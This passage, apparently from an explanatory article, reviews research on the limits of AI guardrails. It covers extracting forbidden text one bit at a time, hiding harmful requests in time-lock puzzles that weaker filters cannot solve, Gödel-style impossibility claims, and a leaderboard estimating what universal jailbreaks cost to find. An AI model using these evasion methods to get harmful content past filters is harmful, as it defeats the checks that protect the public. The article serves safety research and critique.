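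However, it might not be the bakery's recipe. The attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues recognise that this can make the attack impractical. In an extreme case, a user who asks only for single letters must already know the whole text.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a worst case in which a service permits only two different answers. If the model followed instructions perfectly, a user could in theory still extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. A 400-token recipe has roughly 1,600 characters, or 12,800 bits at eight bits per character, so the user would need about 12,800 queries. A service that watched for unusual accounts would have many chances to notice the attack. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend access controls and user monitoring, which computer security already uses for problems without a complete solution.

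### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied a different limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. A filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so the model may be able to work out something the filter can't.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes little work to create but a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. In the standard version, the solver has to calculate:

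r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. As a toy example, let n = 35, r = 2 and t = 5. The solver squares 2 five times, keeping only the remainder each time, and gets 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can replace the exponent 32 with 8 and reach 11 after three squarings. With large primes and a large t, the creator saves an enormous amount of work, and running many computers in parallel doesn't help the solver.

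If a prompt hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes time to solve, a model with enough time can recover the request, but a much faster filter can't. Ball and colleagues also show that such prompts can look statistically the same as harmless ones. They conclude that for some models, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish the two. A related theorem covers filters that reword prompts, if a hidden signal can survive the rewording.

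The proof establishes this only for some models. It constructs a model that looks for time-lock puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions they contain, behaviour that Ball and colleagues describe as contrived. They don't show that any existing chatbot behaves this way. The result also rests on the standard but unproven assumption that time-lock puzzles are secure. The theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues argue that a service with such a filter might as well use it as the chatbot.

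An output check could still catch the answer to the hidden request. If the model solves the puzzle and writes out a cake recipe, the recipe is as easy to recognise as ever. A separate theorem covers output filters, including ones that read the prompt and use more computation than the model. Its proof again constructs a special model, and also a special definition of harm. Under this construction, telling a harmful answer from a harmless one requires solving a puzzle that is too long for any practical filter.

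Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem is more relevant to cases like their example of a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients. It also applies only to filters outside the model. Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal activations, so neither theorem covers it, but that doesn't prove the probe is secure.

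### Finite sets of guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that every finite set of guardrails can be defeated by at least one prompt. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the paper appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

The proof, as given in the 2025 manuscript of *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. It considers a statement about a prompt x:

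every program that outputs x is longer than n

Suppose a checker could prove, for some prompt x, that no program shorter than n bits outputs x. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and output it. Only the number n takes more space in this program as n grows, and even a million needs just 20 binary digits. For a large enough n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it outputs x, which contradicts the statement. Since there are infinitely many possible prompts, the statement must be true of some of them, but the checker can't prove it for any.

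This is a sound way to show that some truths are unprovable, but the truth here is about the length of programs and has no evident connection with whether a prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail lets it through. The proof even takes x from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. It doesn't justify Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy.

Taken literally, the claim also has counterexamples. Kim and colleagues used a filter that blocked every answer containing "purple". This filter is a single finite rule, and no prompt can get the word past it. The claim is more plausible for a useful chatbot and a vague rule such as "block harmful answers". The long record of successful jailbreaks supports it in that case, but Gödel's theorem does not.

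Real systems also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Vassilev points out that nobody has the resources to test them all. This is a convincing argument that exhaustive testing is impractical, although a finite list could in principle be checked.

Vassilev also notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt. In its June 2026 account of the work, NIST recommends constant testing, regular updates and preparation for quick recovery. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

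### What an attack costs to find

None of these proofs gives a price. For an attacker who tries candidates at random, a simple estimate is:

expected cost = cost of testing one candidate / share of candidates that work

If each test costs $5 and one candidate in 50 works, the attacker can expect to spend $250. If one in a million works, the expected cost is $5 million. An attack exists in both cases, so proving that one exists does not distinguish between the two systems.

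In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) estimated such costs for systems from four companies. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and assembled 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced tester put together another 500. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

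| System, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Total | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The lower limit of $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24. Both estimates are for an attacker using FAR.AI's tools, and they vary considerably with the attacker's skill. On Grok, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations.

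The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas.

The zeros are strong evidence that the companies differ, but they don't show that two of the systems are unbreakable. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share of working combinations could still be as high as about 0.3%. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations above 100 million, so hundreds of thousands could still work.

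They also left out attacks that adjust to a system's responses, which they expect to be more effective against the best-defended systems. Such attacks had broken most of the early defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and Anthropic's paid testers had found a few serious weaknesses in its classifiers. A determined attacker's cost may therefore be quite different from the one on the leaderboard.

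The judge probably made the counts too low. An answer counted as harmful only if three automatic ratings agreed. When checked against human labels on 600 answers, this method missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. Errors of this size could easily change the totals for Grok and Gemini, but they are unlikely to explain a difference between hundreds and none.

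The results are much weaker evidence about output checks. Timm and colleagues sent prompts through each company's ordinary programming interface and scored the responses. Refusal training, a prompt filter, a monitor of the model's reasoning or an output check could have stopped a failed attack, and the response usually wouldn't reveal which one had. Claude Fable 5's filters also interrupted many ordinary queries, and a ranking by robustness alone doesn't account for that. To measure the output check's effect, a company would have to run the same attacks and harmless requests with the check on and off, changing nothing else, and compare how many of each were blocked.
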